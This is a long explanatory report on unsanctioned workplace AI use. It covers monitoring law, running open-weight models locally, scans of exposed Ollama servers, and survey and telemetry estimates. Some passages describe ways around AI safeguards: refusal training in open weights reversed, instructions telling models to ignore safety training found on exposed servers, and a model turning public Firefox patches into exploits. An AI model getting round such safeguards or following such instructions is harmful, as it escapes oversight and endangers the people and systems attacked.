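American employers have far more freedom to monitor their own equipment. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages but allows it with consent, which employers commonly obtain through a policy that staff accept when they join. No general federal law requires the monitoring to be proportionate, and workplaces without a union have no equivalent of a works council. New York requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring, but not to show that the monitoring is necessary.

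*City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) is a US comparison to Bărbulescu's case. A California police department read the messages on an officer's work pager to find out why he kept exceeding his text allowance, and many of them were private. The US Supreme Court unanimously found the search reasonable. The constitutional rule it applied covers only public employers, and private companies generally have more freedom.

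This freedom does not extend to the employee's own account. Federal law also prohibits unauthorised access to stored communications, so an employer that guessed a password and opened an employee's private chatbot history could face a lawsuit. An American company can therefore learn much more than a European one about personal accounts used on its laptops, but hardly more about those used on private phones.

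### Management software on private phones

An employer can see anything on a private phone only if the owner agrees to enrol it, which means installing the company's management software. There is a reasonable case for enrolment, because it lets the company set up its approved AI app, require a screen lock, and remove company data if the phone is lost or the employee leaves. Some controls also depend on it. For example, OpenAI's method for limiting people to approved workspaces works in its phone apps only if management software has installed the company's certificates.

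Bello and Hastings offer a way to think about what other controls can achieve. They assume that, when employees own the accounts, an organisation can enforce only a quarter of what AI governance frameworks nominally cover. The shortfall is the initial gap, *G₀*. Their model has seven types of technical control, among them data loss prevention and cloud access security brokers. If an organisation uses a share *c* of the seven, the remaining gap is:

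G = G₀(1 − 0.9c)

With three of the seven controls, about 61% of the gap remains, and with all seven, only 10%. The quarter and the 0.9 are modelling assumptions, so these percentages are not measurements. The controls act mainly on systems the company runs. If an employee uses a private account on an unmanaged phone, most of them don't apply, and the gap stays close to *G₀* whatever the company has bought. The main exception is control over file access, because an employee cannot copy a document they can't open.

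Enrolling a personal phone in company device management reveals little about private AI use if the phone keeps work and private apps apart. The employer manages the work area and cannot look into the private one. It can stop people from copying text out of a work app, but it cannot see what they ask a private chatbot in their own words. To see that, the company would have to inspect the phone's private traffic or take control of the whole device, which would be hard to defend as proportionate in Europe. The employee's consent might not help, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse a request from their employer.

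Employer access to personal devices also puts people off enrolling them. Research on bring-your-own-device programmes, in which staff use their own phones and computers for work, relies heavily on attitude surveys, where fear that the employer will see private data is a recurring reason for reluctance. Stated reluctance is weak evidence of what people do when enrolment is the only way to get work email on their phone. But those who refuse can still use AI on their unenrolled phones, and the people most anxious to keep their AI use private have the most reason to refuse.

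Bello and Hastings instead conclude from these programmes that personal devices spread through workplaces before employers had effective rules for them. As a result, companies were arguing about who owned the data and who managed the device when people already depended on using their own devices for work. Private chatbot accounts have spread in much the same way. The parallel is imperfect, because a company can require a phone to be enrolled before it can access company email, whereas employees can use a private chatbot without any access to the company's systems.

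An employer can also restrict the phones themselves. Baker Tilly reports that Germany's Federal Labour Court has ruled that a company may ban the use of private smartphones during working hours without the works council's consent. A factory can enforce such a ban without software or access to anyone's messages by having supervisors walk the floor, but a company whose staff work from home has no comparable way to check.

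## Open-weight models run on the user's own computer

Running a model locally, unlike using a private chatbot account, leaves no log with a provider. This used to matter little because models small enough for a home computer were too weak for most office work, but they have improved a lot. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes running a 17 GB model on a laptop and a small desktop machine, where it wrote software, operated tools and located objects in photographs.

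### From download to answer

Willison's model has 27 billion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. To use such a model, a person first downloads its parameters, also known as weights, from a public site such as Hugging Face. Most people download a compressed copy. Alibaba's previous version was 55.6 GB as published, but Willison's *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) describes a 16.8 GB copy. The compression method, called *quantisation*, stores each parameter in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the usual loss in quality at one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests on which the uncompressed model scored 46.

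A program such as Ollama or LM Studio then loads the file into memory, ideally the fast memory of a graphics card, and reserves space there for the conversation. By default, LM Studio limited Willison's model to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model used all of them reasoning through even ordinary problems, so Willison raised the limit to 262,144.

To answer, the model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text and repeats the calculation. For every token, the processor reads all the parameters, or in some designs a selection of them, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text. The chip in Willison's laptop can read 614 GB a second, enough to read a 17 GB file about 36 times. In practice, Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second, compared with 74 and 184 for two of OpenAI's hosted models. One drawing took 21 minutes on the default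 setting, which makes the model reason at great length, and just over two minutes with reasoning switched off.

The program then displays the answer or, if the model is being used as an agent, carries out the action. Only the download needs an internet connection. The model on Willison's laptop built a small web tool while the laptop was offline.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 20 × 4 ÷ 8 = 10 GB. Files are often larger because they store some parts at higher precision, which is why Willison's model takes up 17 GB rather than the 13.5 GB this formula gives.

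Working memory comes on top of this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a simple sum:

Memory = weights + KV cache + overhead

The KV cache stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them. For a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI assumes roughly 7 GB of cache and 2 GB of overhead for supporting software. The 20-billion-parameter model would then need about 19 GB in total. At 20,000 tokens, the average length of an answer from some reasoning models, the cache alone would take about 16 GB.

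Some newer models need less memory. Google's *Gemma 4 31B* reports that the company's Gemma 4 models save memory because many of their layers use only a limited stretch of the preceding text.

The table gives examples from 2026. Several come from *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Willison's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) gives the file sizes for that model. Sizes marked "about" are estimates, calculated by multiplying the parameter count by Epoch AI's average of 0.54 bytes per parameter. None of the sizes includes the KV cache.

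| Computer | Memory | Models that fit, with the size of their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | K2 Horizon 7B (about 4 GB), Gemma 4 12B (6.7 GB) |
| Gaming computer | 24 to 32 GB on the graphics card | Qwen3.8 27B (17 GB), Gemma 4 31B (17.5 GB), Nanbeige4.3-33B (about 18 GB) |
| Top-end laptop or small server | 128 GB | gpt-oss-120B (63 GB), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (73 to 79 GB), DeepSeek V4 Flash (81 GB) |
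| Data-centre server | Several hundred GB or more | GLM-5.2 (about 400 GB), DeepSeek V4 Pro (about 900 GB) |

The models in the third row are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, so it generates text much faster than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. The whole model still has to fit into memory, as Google explains for its own mixture-of-experts model.

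Ordinary laptops can also run increasingly capable models. In November 2026, K2 Horizon 7B scored 263 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, slightly above the 254 of Gemma 4 31B, which Google had released in April and which needs more than four times the memory. At least on that index, an office laptop could by then run a model as capable as one that had needed a gaming computer in the spring.

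### What disappears without a provider

A company that hosts a model has an account for each user and a log of what the user entered. It can run classifiers, which are programs that check conversations for signs of misuse, suspend users, and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. None of these controls are available when the model runs on the user's own computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer gives them up permanently when it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the weights and run the model on a private system.

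Developers can train a model to decline harmful requests, and this safeguard remains when users download the model. But AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. When the institute tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, refusals were only a minor obstacle.

The impossibility of recall has an advantage for ordinary users, who can rely on the model staying as it is.

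Local inference also prevents some leaks. If an employee summarises a confidential report with a local model on a company laptop, the text never reaches an outside server, so the kind of leak that alarmed Samsung cannot happen. An employer that worries mainly about leaks might reasonably prefer this to a private chatbot account. But local inference does nothing to keep unchecked AI text out of a regulatory filing, and the employer loses the connection record that a hosted chatbot would have left.

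A managed laptop still holds the kinds of traces that Canale and Soulis's detector checks for, along with a model file of several gigabytes. If the employee downloaded the model over the company network, the network log may also show an unusually large transfer.

Some software keeps far more than that. When Willison connected the model to a coding agent called Pi, it saved a transcript of the session on the laptop. An employer entitled to examine such a laptop could read the whole conversation, which a network log of hosted use would not reveal. But the employee can delete the transcript.

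### Open-weight models on somebody else's server

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, rather than running the models themselves. Artificial Analysis lists ten companies that rent out Qwen3.8 27B, including Nebius, DeepInfra and CoreWeave. DeepInfra's customers send their prompts to its servers, so it can log or filter the prompts and close a customer's account. Alibaba, which trained the model, may not learn anything about this use.

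Where a model runs matters more for monitoring than whether its weights are public. Oversight is still patchier when users rent access to an open-weight model than when they use a closed one, because hosting companies can have different policies on logging and misuse, and a suspension by one does not bind the others.

Ollama runs models on the user's laptop, but Ollama's cloud can run models that are too big for the laptop with the same setup, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. An employer that finds Ollama on a laptop therefore cannot tell from the program alone whether a confidential report stayed on that laptop. Network logs can help, since the cloud version has to send the text out.

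A company can also run an open-weight model on its own server as a sanctioned channel, give staff access through their work accounts, and log every prompt without involving an outside provider. Running the same model on a home computer may leave no record outside the home.

### How far small models trail the best hosted ones

In August 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate of how far the best open-weight models that can run on a home computer with Nvidia's top gaming card lag behind the best models of any kind. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores over time and measured the average distance between the lines in months. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote on which answer they prefer.

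The lag is longer on LM Arena than on the other three tests, which may understate it somewhat because, according to Epoch AI, developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. But LM Arena relies on votes, and people may reward a pleasant style. The scores also came from several sources, including developers' own reports, which tend to be slightly higher than outsiders' results.

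Epoch AI's measurement is more than a year old, but later scores allow a rough update. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* reported that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier. The smaller model did better on agent tasks but far worse on a test of factual knowledge and avoiding false answers, scoring −42 to GPT-5's −10. Artificial Analysis links this weakness to size, because a model with fewer parameters can recall fewer facts.

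Four months later the gap looked smaller. Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) that the model was one point behind the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the programmer yaroslavvb had calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026. Together these comparisons suggest that in August 2026 a model for a gaming computer trailed closed models by five or six months. The estimate is crude because GLM-5.2's score moved from 51 to 53 between the two comparisons, and because Artificial Analysis tests models at full precision, while people at home usually run compressed copies.

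The evidence is better for open-weight models of any size, most of which need a server. In May 2026 Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and looked for the last day on which no closed model had been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with.

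Epoch AI says this may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and because closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the current difference in ability. In yaroslavvb's data from June 2026, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind the closed model it matched, but it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60.

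The lag varies by skill too. AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. AISI had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the simulated-network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they have no active defenders. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

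More recent results are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

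None of these tests measures waiting time. A developer writing for Pedal Assist Coding found that Qwen 3.8 produced good results on a 64 GB desktop Mac but took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet, a hosted model, on some tasks. Georgi Gerganov, creator of the widely used local-inference software llama.cpp, used the previous version of Qwen almost daily for what he called "small mundane tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Someone with a deadline may well choose a hosted model even when the local one could do the job.

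### How long monitoring covers a new capability

When a new ability appears first in closed models, their providers can monitor how people use it and cut off those who misuse it. If open-weight models catch up after four to seven months, anyone with a suitable server can use the same ability without a provider monitoring them. People with only a gaming computer may get it soon afterwards, although small models are weaker on facts and perhaps on other things the main indexes don't measure.

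AISI thinks defenders with access to the strongest closed models should use the months before open-weight models catch up to find and fix weaknesses. This time matters more when abilities jump, as AISI saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match such jumps on the same schedule. The lag is an average of past cases, and it would grow if the leading open-weight developers slowed down or stopped publishing their weights.

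A recent experiment illustrates what can fall outside provider monitoring. According to Epoch AI, its researchers gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes for six releases into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 belongs to a family of very large models, so few people could run it at home, but its developer cannot take it back from those who have downloaded it.

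After the window closes, many people will keep using hosted models because they are faster and need no setup, and provider monitoring can still catch misuse among them. But providers can no longer assume that suspending a user ends the misuse, since the user may carry on elsewhere.

The lag gives an employer hardly any protection even while it lasts, because a year-old model on a home computer can do common office tasks, such as drafting emails, well enough.

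### What can be counted

Nobody can count prompts on private computers, so researchers and companies count other things. Downloads are the most obvious substitute, but a person who downloads a model once may use it every day for a year or only for ten minutes. An automated system might also download the same file hundreds of times. Downloads of a single model are also split among several publishers that offer compressed copies. Willison, for example, used copies of Qwen models from at least three publishers.

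Ollama says that 8.9 million developers use it each month, twice as many as in January 2026, and that it gains almost a million installations a week. These are the company's own figures, released when it announced $65 million in new funding. The Next Web's page on the figures does not separate people who run models on their own machines from those who use Ollama's cloud. The figures also leave out LM Studio and other programs, and some of the installations may be repeats.

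Internet scans provide more independent evidence. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to look for these open servers. Their study, *Silent Brothers*, found 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days.

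That number is much larger than the number of servers open at any one time. Of the servers in that total, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. SentinelLABS estimates a stable core of about 23,000 servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted 21,100 on a single day in September 2025. Home internet connections can also change address, so some computers may be counted several times in the larger total.

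The count depends heavily on who is scanning. In September 2025, the same month Censys found 21,100 servers, researchers at Cisco Talos found only 1,139 open Ollama servers using Shodan, a rival search engine for internet-connected devices. insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, repeated the Shodan query in April 2026 and found more than 25,000. The author accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but thinks this cannot explain a 22-fold rise. The Censys count makes growth of that size doubtful, because it suggests that many of the servers missing from Shodan's earlier count were probably already online.

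Even a perfect scan would miss ordinary local use, because a laptop running Ollama with its default settings does not answer requests from the internet. The scans also pick up machines that are not personal computers. In one SentinelLABS classification, large cloud companies hosted 32% of the open servers, and telecom and residential networks hosted another 32%. A scan can show that a server is available, but not how often its owner uses it or what for.

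The scans are more useful for learning which models people keep. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, although Google had released Gemma 2 in June 2024. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats used 4 bits. If private laptops are similar, many people run models well behind the best that would fit, and the models they use at home lag the best hosted models by longer than the benchmark comparisons suggest. SentinelLABS found standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training on 201 servers, but there may be more, because it could read only the instructions that servers revealed.

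Developer surveys have a different weakness. Canale and Soulis cite the 2026 Stack Overflow survey of more than 30,000 people, in which Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) were the leading coding agents. But many coding agents can work with either a hosted or a local model, so knowing which tool someone used is not enough to tell where the model ran. Researchers could ask about this directly, but the answers would still describe software developers, who are much more likely than accountants or nurses to have the equipment and patience for local models.

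Nobody has a defensible estimate of local use as a share of all AI use. Hosting companies can count the tokens they generate, but nobody collects that figure from private computers. The number of installations cannot be converted into tokens without knowing how much each person uses the software. Peter Fenton, an investor who sits on Ollama's board, predicts that open-weight models will generate the "supermajority" of tokens within 18 to 24 months. Fenton has a financial interest in that outcome, and his prediction does not separate local models from rented ones.

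Researchers could get a first estimate of local model use by recording the computer activity of a panel of volunteers, though people who value local models for their privacy would be the least likely to join. There is hardly any evidence so far on office workers outside software development. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed managers, who talked mainly about public chatbots but had no way of seeing a model on an employee's home computer.

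## How much AI use goes unseen

Researchers can estimate hidden AI use by surveying people or by counting what monitoring software records. People leave things out of their answers, and the software misses private phones and home computers. Estimates of how many employees use AI outside their employer's channels range from about 7% to about half. Much of that range comes from differences in what each study counted, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing the methods behind them.

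### Direct questions

Most figures come from surveys that ask people whether they use AI. Surveys can cover use on any device and ask what the AI was for. Their main weakness is *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence on this bias across many subjects and consider it a widespread threat to survey results.

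Workers have reasons not to disclose their AI use. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) presents field evidence that concern for their image discourages people from using AI where others can see it, even when avoiding it makes their work worse. It also cites research in which physicians thought less of the clinical skills of colleagues who relied on generative AI. A doctor who expects that reaction might avoid AI or might use it and deny it, and researchers cannot distinguish between the two by asking directly.

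The wording of a question can also hide rule-breaking. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, researchers asked staff whether they knew the AI policy. The possible answers included "Yes, and follows it", but none for people who knew the policy and ignored it. The organisation commissioned the study and a staff member interviewed participants, which may have made people even more careful in their answers.

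Even a well-worded survey question can leave a wide range of estimates for forbidden AI use. Edinburgh Napier University surveyed more than 6,000 students at UK universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% said they used it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden. So the share who sometimes break the rules could be anywhere from about 5% to a third, even if everyone answered honestly.

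### Questions about other people

Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tried to get around the bias by asking students about each other, since people who won't admit to something themselves may be willing to say that their friends do it. The researchers presented the paper, *Underreporting of AI Use*, in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers, but had collected the answers more than a year earlier.

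In an anonymous survey of 338 Chicago undergraduates, 60% said they used AI tools, while 90% believed that the average student on campus did, according to The Hechinger Report. The answers about frequency differed even more. Imas said in Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for their peers was four to five days. The two sets of answers should roughly agree, according to the University of Chicago's account of the study, because the respondents belong to the same population as their peers.

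The researchers then showed the results to another 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap. Most attributed it to shame. Some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework alone. Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to 90% than to 60%, and mentions seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops during class. But Imas accepts that nobody can be sure without records from the students' computers.

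The other explanation is that students overestimate how much their peers use AI. They hear people talk about ChatGPT and see it on screens in the library, but they don't notice the students who work without it. Research has often found that students overestimate their peers' drinking too. The follow-up survey can't show which explanation is right, because its 98 students knew no more about other people's habits than the original 338.

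The yes-or-no comparison is also unreliable if the question was about the average student, as The Hechinger Report describes it. Everyone could then truthfully answer yes as soon as more than half of students used AI, so true use of 60% would fit the results without anyone lying. The frequency answers are harder to explain away, since a typical student's own answer should match what others say about a typical student. The study therefore gives good reason to think that 60% was too low, but only weak evidence that the true figure was 90%.

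Students elsewhere have since reported more use. The blogger levon003 (2026) reports in *Research paper* that in a spring 2026 survey by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher at one US university, 84% of students said they used generative AI at least once a week. Real growth probably explains part of the difference, but students may also have become less embarrassed to admit using it.

Imas points out that employees may instead overstate their AI use when their company encourages it. A survey at such a company could overstate total AI use and still understate the use of unapproved tools.

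### How a list experiment works

A *list experiment* lets people admit to something without the researcher learning who did. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week" and "I have changed jobs since 2020". The other gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I used an AI tool that my employer has not approved". Respondents report only how many statements apply to them.

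Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements equally often. Any difference between the average counts must then come from the sensitive statement:

Prevalence = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

Suppose the averages are 1.86 and 1.50. The difference is 0.36, so an estimated 36% of people have used an unapproved tool.

The drawback is that the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the counts, the standard error of the difference is:

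√(0.9²/500 + 0.9²/500) ≈ 0.057

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 11 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be from 25% to 47%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of only about three points. To get that precision from the list, the researcher would need about 6,900 people in each group.

The method also fails if the sensitive statement changes how people respond to the harmless ones, or if people still lie. Someone to whom every statement applies would reveal that by reporting the maximum, so they may report one fewer. Researchers try to prevent this by including one harmless statement almost everyone accepts and another almost everyone rejects.

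Another method uses a coin toss to hide individual answers. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 68% say yes, 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 18 come from the 50% who tossed tails, so prevalence is again 36%. Imas thinks such methods work less well when people don't want to admit something even to themselves. The same may be true of list experiments, since respondents still have to include the statement in their count.

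### Cheating with ChatGPT in Vietnam

In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) used a list experiment with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. The control group of 457 saw four harmless statements, such as that they had received a top mark in some subject. Another 467 students saw the same four and a fifth, that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT.

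The average counts were 1.821 and 2.058, which implies that 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers asked the control group directly, only 9.6% admitted it. Nguyen and Goto describe the difference as almost threefold, but the ratio is closer to two and a half. The standard error was 6.8 points, so the 95% range for cheating is about 10% to 37%. The range for the gap between the two methods is almost nothing to about 28 points. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that students concealed cheating, but very weak evidence of how much they concealed.

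The remaining students saw a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future. The list put the share who intended to at 21.6% and the direct question put it at 22.5%, so there was no sign that students were hiding their intentions. One possible reason is that the university punishes past cheating, and expels repeat offenders, but can hardly punish students for intending to cheat.

Results for smaller groups are much less reliable. The paper estimates that 30.1% of men in their first two years had cheated, and that this rate was 40.1 percentage points higher than the rate for women at the same stage. This implies a rate of minus 10% for those women, which is impossible and shows how far chance can shift a list experiment's estimates once researchers divide the sample.

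This study does not justify multiplying workplace figures by two and a half. Nguyen and Goto asked about cheating, which is more shameful than using AI, and their respondents risked failing a course. An office worker who drafts an email in a private chatbot account may see no reason to hide it.

### Surveys of employees

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a firm that sells advice to companies, including on AI. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

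The survey's best-known finding is that 58% of employees regularly use AI at work, but "regularly" includes people who use it only every few months. Only 31% used AI at least weekly, and 27% never used it intentionally at work.

The questions about access are more useful for estimating hidden use. Among employees who used AI, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools their employer provided, and 18% paid for public tools (people could choose more than one answer). This means 58% of AI users did not report using an employer-provided tool. Since about 73% of all employees used AI at least occasionally, roughly 42% of all employees used AI for work only through tools their employer had not provided.

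That figure can include use that breaks no rules. An employer may allow public chatbots without providing them, and only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Almost one in five didn't know whether there was one. The figure also covers more than chatbots. Of those who used AI at work, 45% listed voice assistants such as Siri among their main tools, so someone who asks a phone to set a meeting reminder could count as a user of free public AI.

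In the same survey, 57% of employees who used AI said they had at some point hidden this or presented AI-generated content as their own work. Use hidden from a manager may still appear in the employer's logs if the employee used a company account. Nearly half admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers suspect that social desirability bias still made these figures too low.

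About a year later, Lenovo, which sells computers and workplace technology services, commissioned a survey of 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries. It ran in December 2025 and January 2026 and covered only organisations with at least 1,000 workers, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. More than 70% used AI every week. Between a fifth and a third used it outside the IT department's oversight, and 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools.

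Only 1% of Lenovo's respondents said they never used AI for work, compared with 27% in the Melbourne survey. AI use grew quickly that year, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Lenovo's survey left out part-time staff and everyone at smaller organisations, and people who rarely use computers at work are probably less likely to answer a survey about workplace technology.

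A newer figure is higher. In October 2026, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. TechRadar published the article and tagged it with the name of Ricoh, an office-technology company. "Unapproved tools" could include file-sharing apps as well as chatbots, so the figure may overstate AI use.

### What monitoring software records

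Telemetry avoids dishonest answers because the software records what people do. Security companies have the most telemetry because they monitor many customers' networks and laptops.

Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of generative AI users who used personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% among customers of Netskope, one of these companies. The share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%, according to Netskope figures reported in TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). At the end of the period, 9% of users had both kinds of account, so about 38% used only personal accounts.

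More people used personal AI accounts even as their share of AI users fell from 78% to 47%, because the total number of AI users tripled in the same year. Electronics Media reports that 15% of workers in Netskope's data used generative AI each month, which implies about 5% a year earlier. Personal-account users therefore rose from roughly 4% of all workers to 7%, although companies moved a growing share of AI use into their own accounts. The calculation is rough because it combines averages across organisations of different sizes.

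Akamai's August 2026 report also gives a figure of 47%, mentioned earlier, but this is the share of AI *conversations* that took place under personal identities. The data come from LayerX, a monitoring company that Akamai had recently bought. Some people sign up for a private subscription with a work email address, and they accounted for 14.4% of the conversations that Akamai classed as corporate. Adding those conversations brings the share outside company licences to about 55%.

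The share of users with personal accounts can be very different from the share of conversations in those accounts. Suppose one employee has 90 conversations in a company account, and nine colleagues have one each in personal accounts. Then 90% of the users have personal accounts, but only 9% of the conversations are in them. In the LayerX data, the average user had 36 conversations, but the busiest 5% had at least 144 each. The type of account these heavy users have therefore has a large effect on the overall share of conversations in personal accounts.

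Neither company's headline figure shows whether the use was for work. An employee who plans a holiday with a private chatbot account on a company laptop counts as a personal-account user, as does one who uploads a contract. Telemetry also misses anyone who switches to a private phone.

Netskope and LayerX can count this use because their software detected it, so in one sense all of it is visible, and their customers could look it up. The 47% does not include use that these tools miss.

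### What the figures have in common

The main figures differ in what they count and in who stands to gain from them.

| Source | When | What it counted | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | AI-using employees who use free public tools | 70% | A university and a consulting firm |
| Netskope | Year to October 2025 | Generative AI users with personal accounts | 47% | A seller of monitoring software |
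| Lenovo, reported by HCAMag | December 2025 to January 2026 | Employees who use AI outside IT oversight | 20% to 33% | A seller of computers and IT services |
| Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | December 2025 to April 2026 | Organisations whose managers reported shadow AI | 26 of 27 | A public research agency |
| Akamai | Published August 2026 | AI conversations under personal identities | 47% | A seller of monitoring software |
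| Hale | Published October 2026 | Workers who use unapproved tools every month | Half | A technology news site |

Security companies benefit when hidden AI use looks common and dangerous, because they sell the remedy. Their counts may still be accurate, and Netskope published the fall from 78% to 47% and called it good news. Commercial interest affects how companies interpret their data more than the counts themselves. For example, Netskope found that incidents of staff sending sensitive data to AI apps doubled in a year, to 223 a month in the average organisation. But prompts rose sixfold over the same period, so incidents per prompt fell by about two thirds.

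Netskope interprets the difference as evidence of undetected leaks, because half of organisations have no enforceable data protection rules for AI apps. That may be part of the explanation, but people may also have become more careful, or many of the new prompts may have been harmless. The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and Netskope has a reason to emphasise undetected leaks because it sells data loss prevention software.

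Companies that pay for monitoring are not typical, because they probably take more trouble to control AI than those that don't. Personal AI accounts may therefore be more common at companies without monitoring software, where they go uncounted.

Surveys and telemetry disagree most about how many people use AI at all. In the LayerX data, 18% of employees used AI every week and 30% every month. In Lenovo's survey, more than 70% used it every week. If the two groups were comparable and everyone told the truth, LayerX's software would be missing about three quarters of weekly users. Some of them may use their phones, but it would be unsafe to treat the whole difference as hidden use, because Lenovo questioned only full-time staff at large organisations, some employees probably exaggerate, and respondents may count AI features that the software does not record as prompts.

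### Firms' answers and workers' answers

Official statistics on AI adoption often come from businesses, whereas many other surveys question workers. The share of workers who report using AI can be much higher than the share of firms that do, even if no workers use it secretly, because firms differ in size. For example, in an economy with 90 firms of ten people and ten firms of 1,000, if only the large firms adopt AI, 10% of firms use it, but they employ 92% of the workers.

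A better comparison uses the same people's answers about themselves and about their employer. The University of Melbourne and KPMG collected both in 17 countries in 2022 and again in 2024. In 2022, 54% of employees said they used AI for work, but only 34% said their organisation used it, so at least 20% used AI in organisations that, as far as they knew, did not. By 2024 the figures were 67% and 71%, so that group could have been much smaller.

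This suggests that many employers caught up with their staff's use of AI after ChatGPT appeared, but it doesn't show that they gained oversight of it. An employee might say that the organisation uses AI when they only know that colleagues do, and an organisation with one approved tool can have many people using others. Workers may also have been unaware of AI in their employer's systems in 2022, in which case the earlier gap is overstated.

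### The Australian infrastructure operators

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed managers because they thought logs and surveys alone would not show how shadow AI fits into an organisation's rules and decisions. They held 27 video interviews with 32 people, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes. Ten of the organisations supplied water or sewerage services, ten supplied energy and seven ran communications networks. Thirteen were in the public sector, and 22 had between 101 and 5,000 employees.

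The researchers recruited people through professional networks and did not pay them. Three researchers analysed six interviews together to agree on how to classify the answers, then worked separately on the rest and compared their interpretations in regular meetings. They did not calculate how often they agreed because they considered the analysis interpretive.

Managers at all but one of the organisations reported shadow AI. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it, and another thought that anyone who denied having it was "probably dreaming". They said its users included field staff, office workers, developers, managers, and administrators with extensive access to company systems. In several organisations, people kept using it after their employer had introduced an approved tool.

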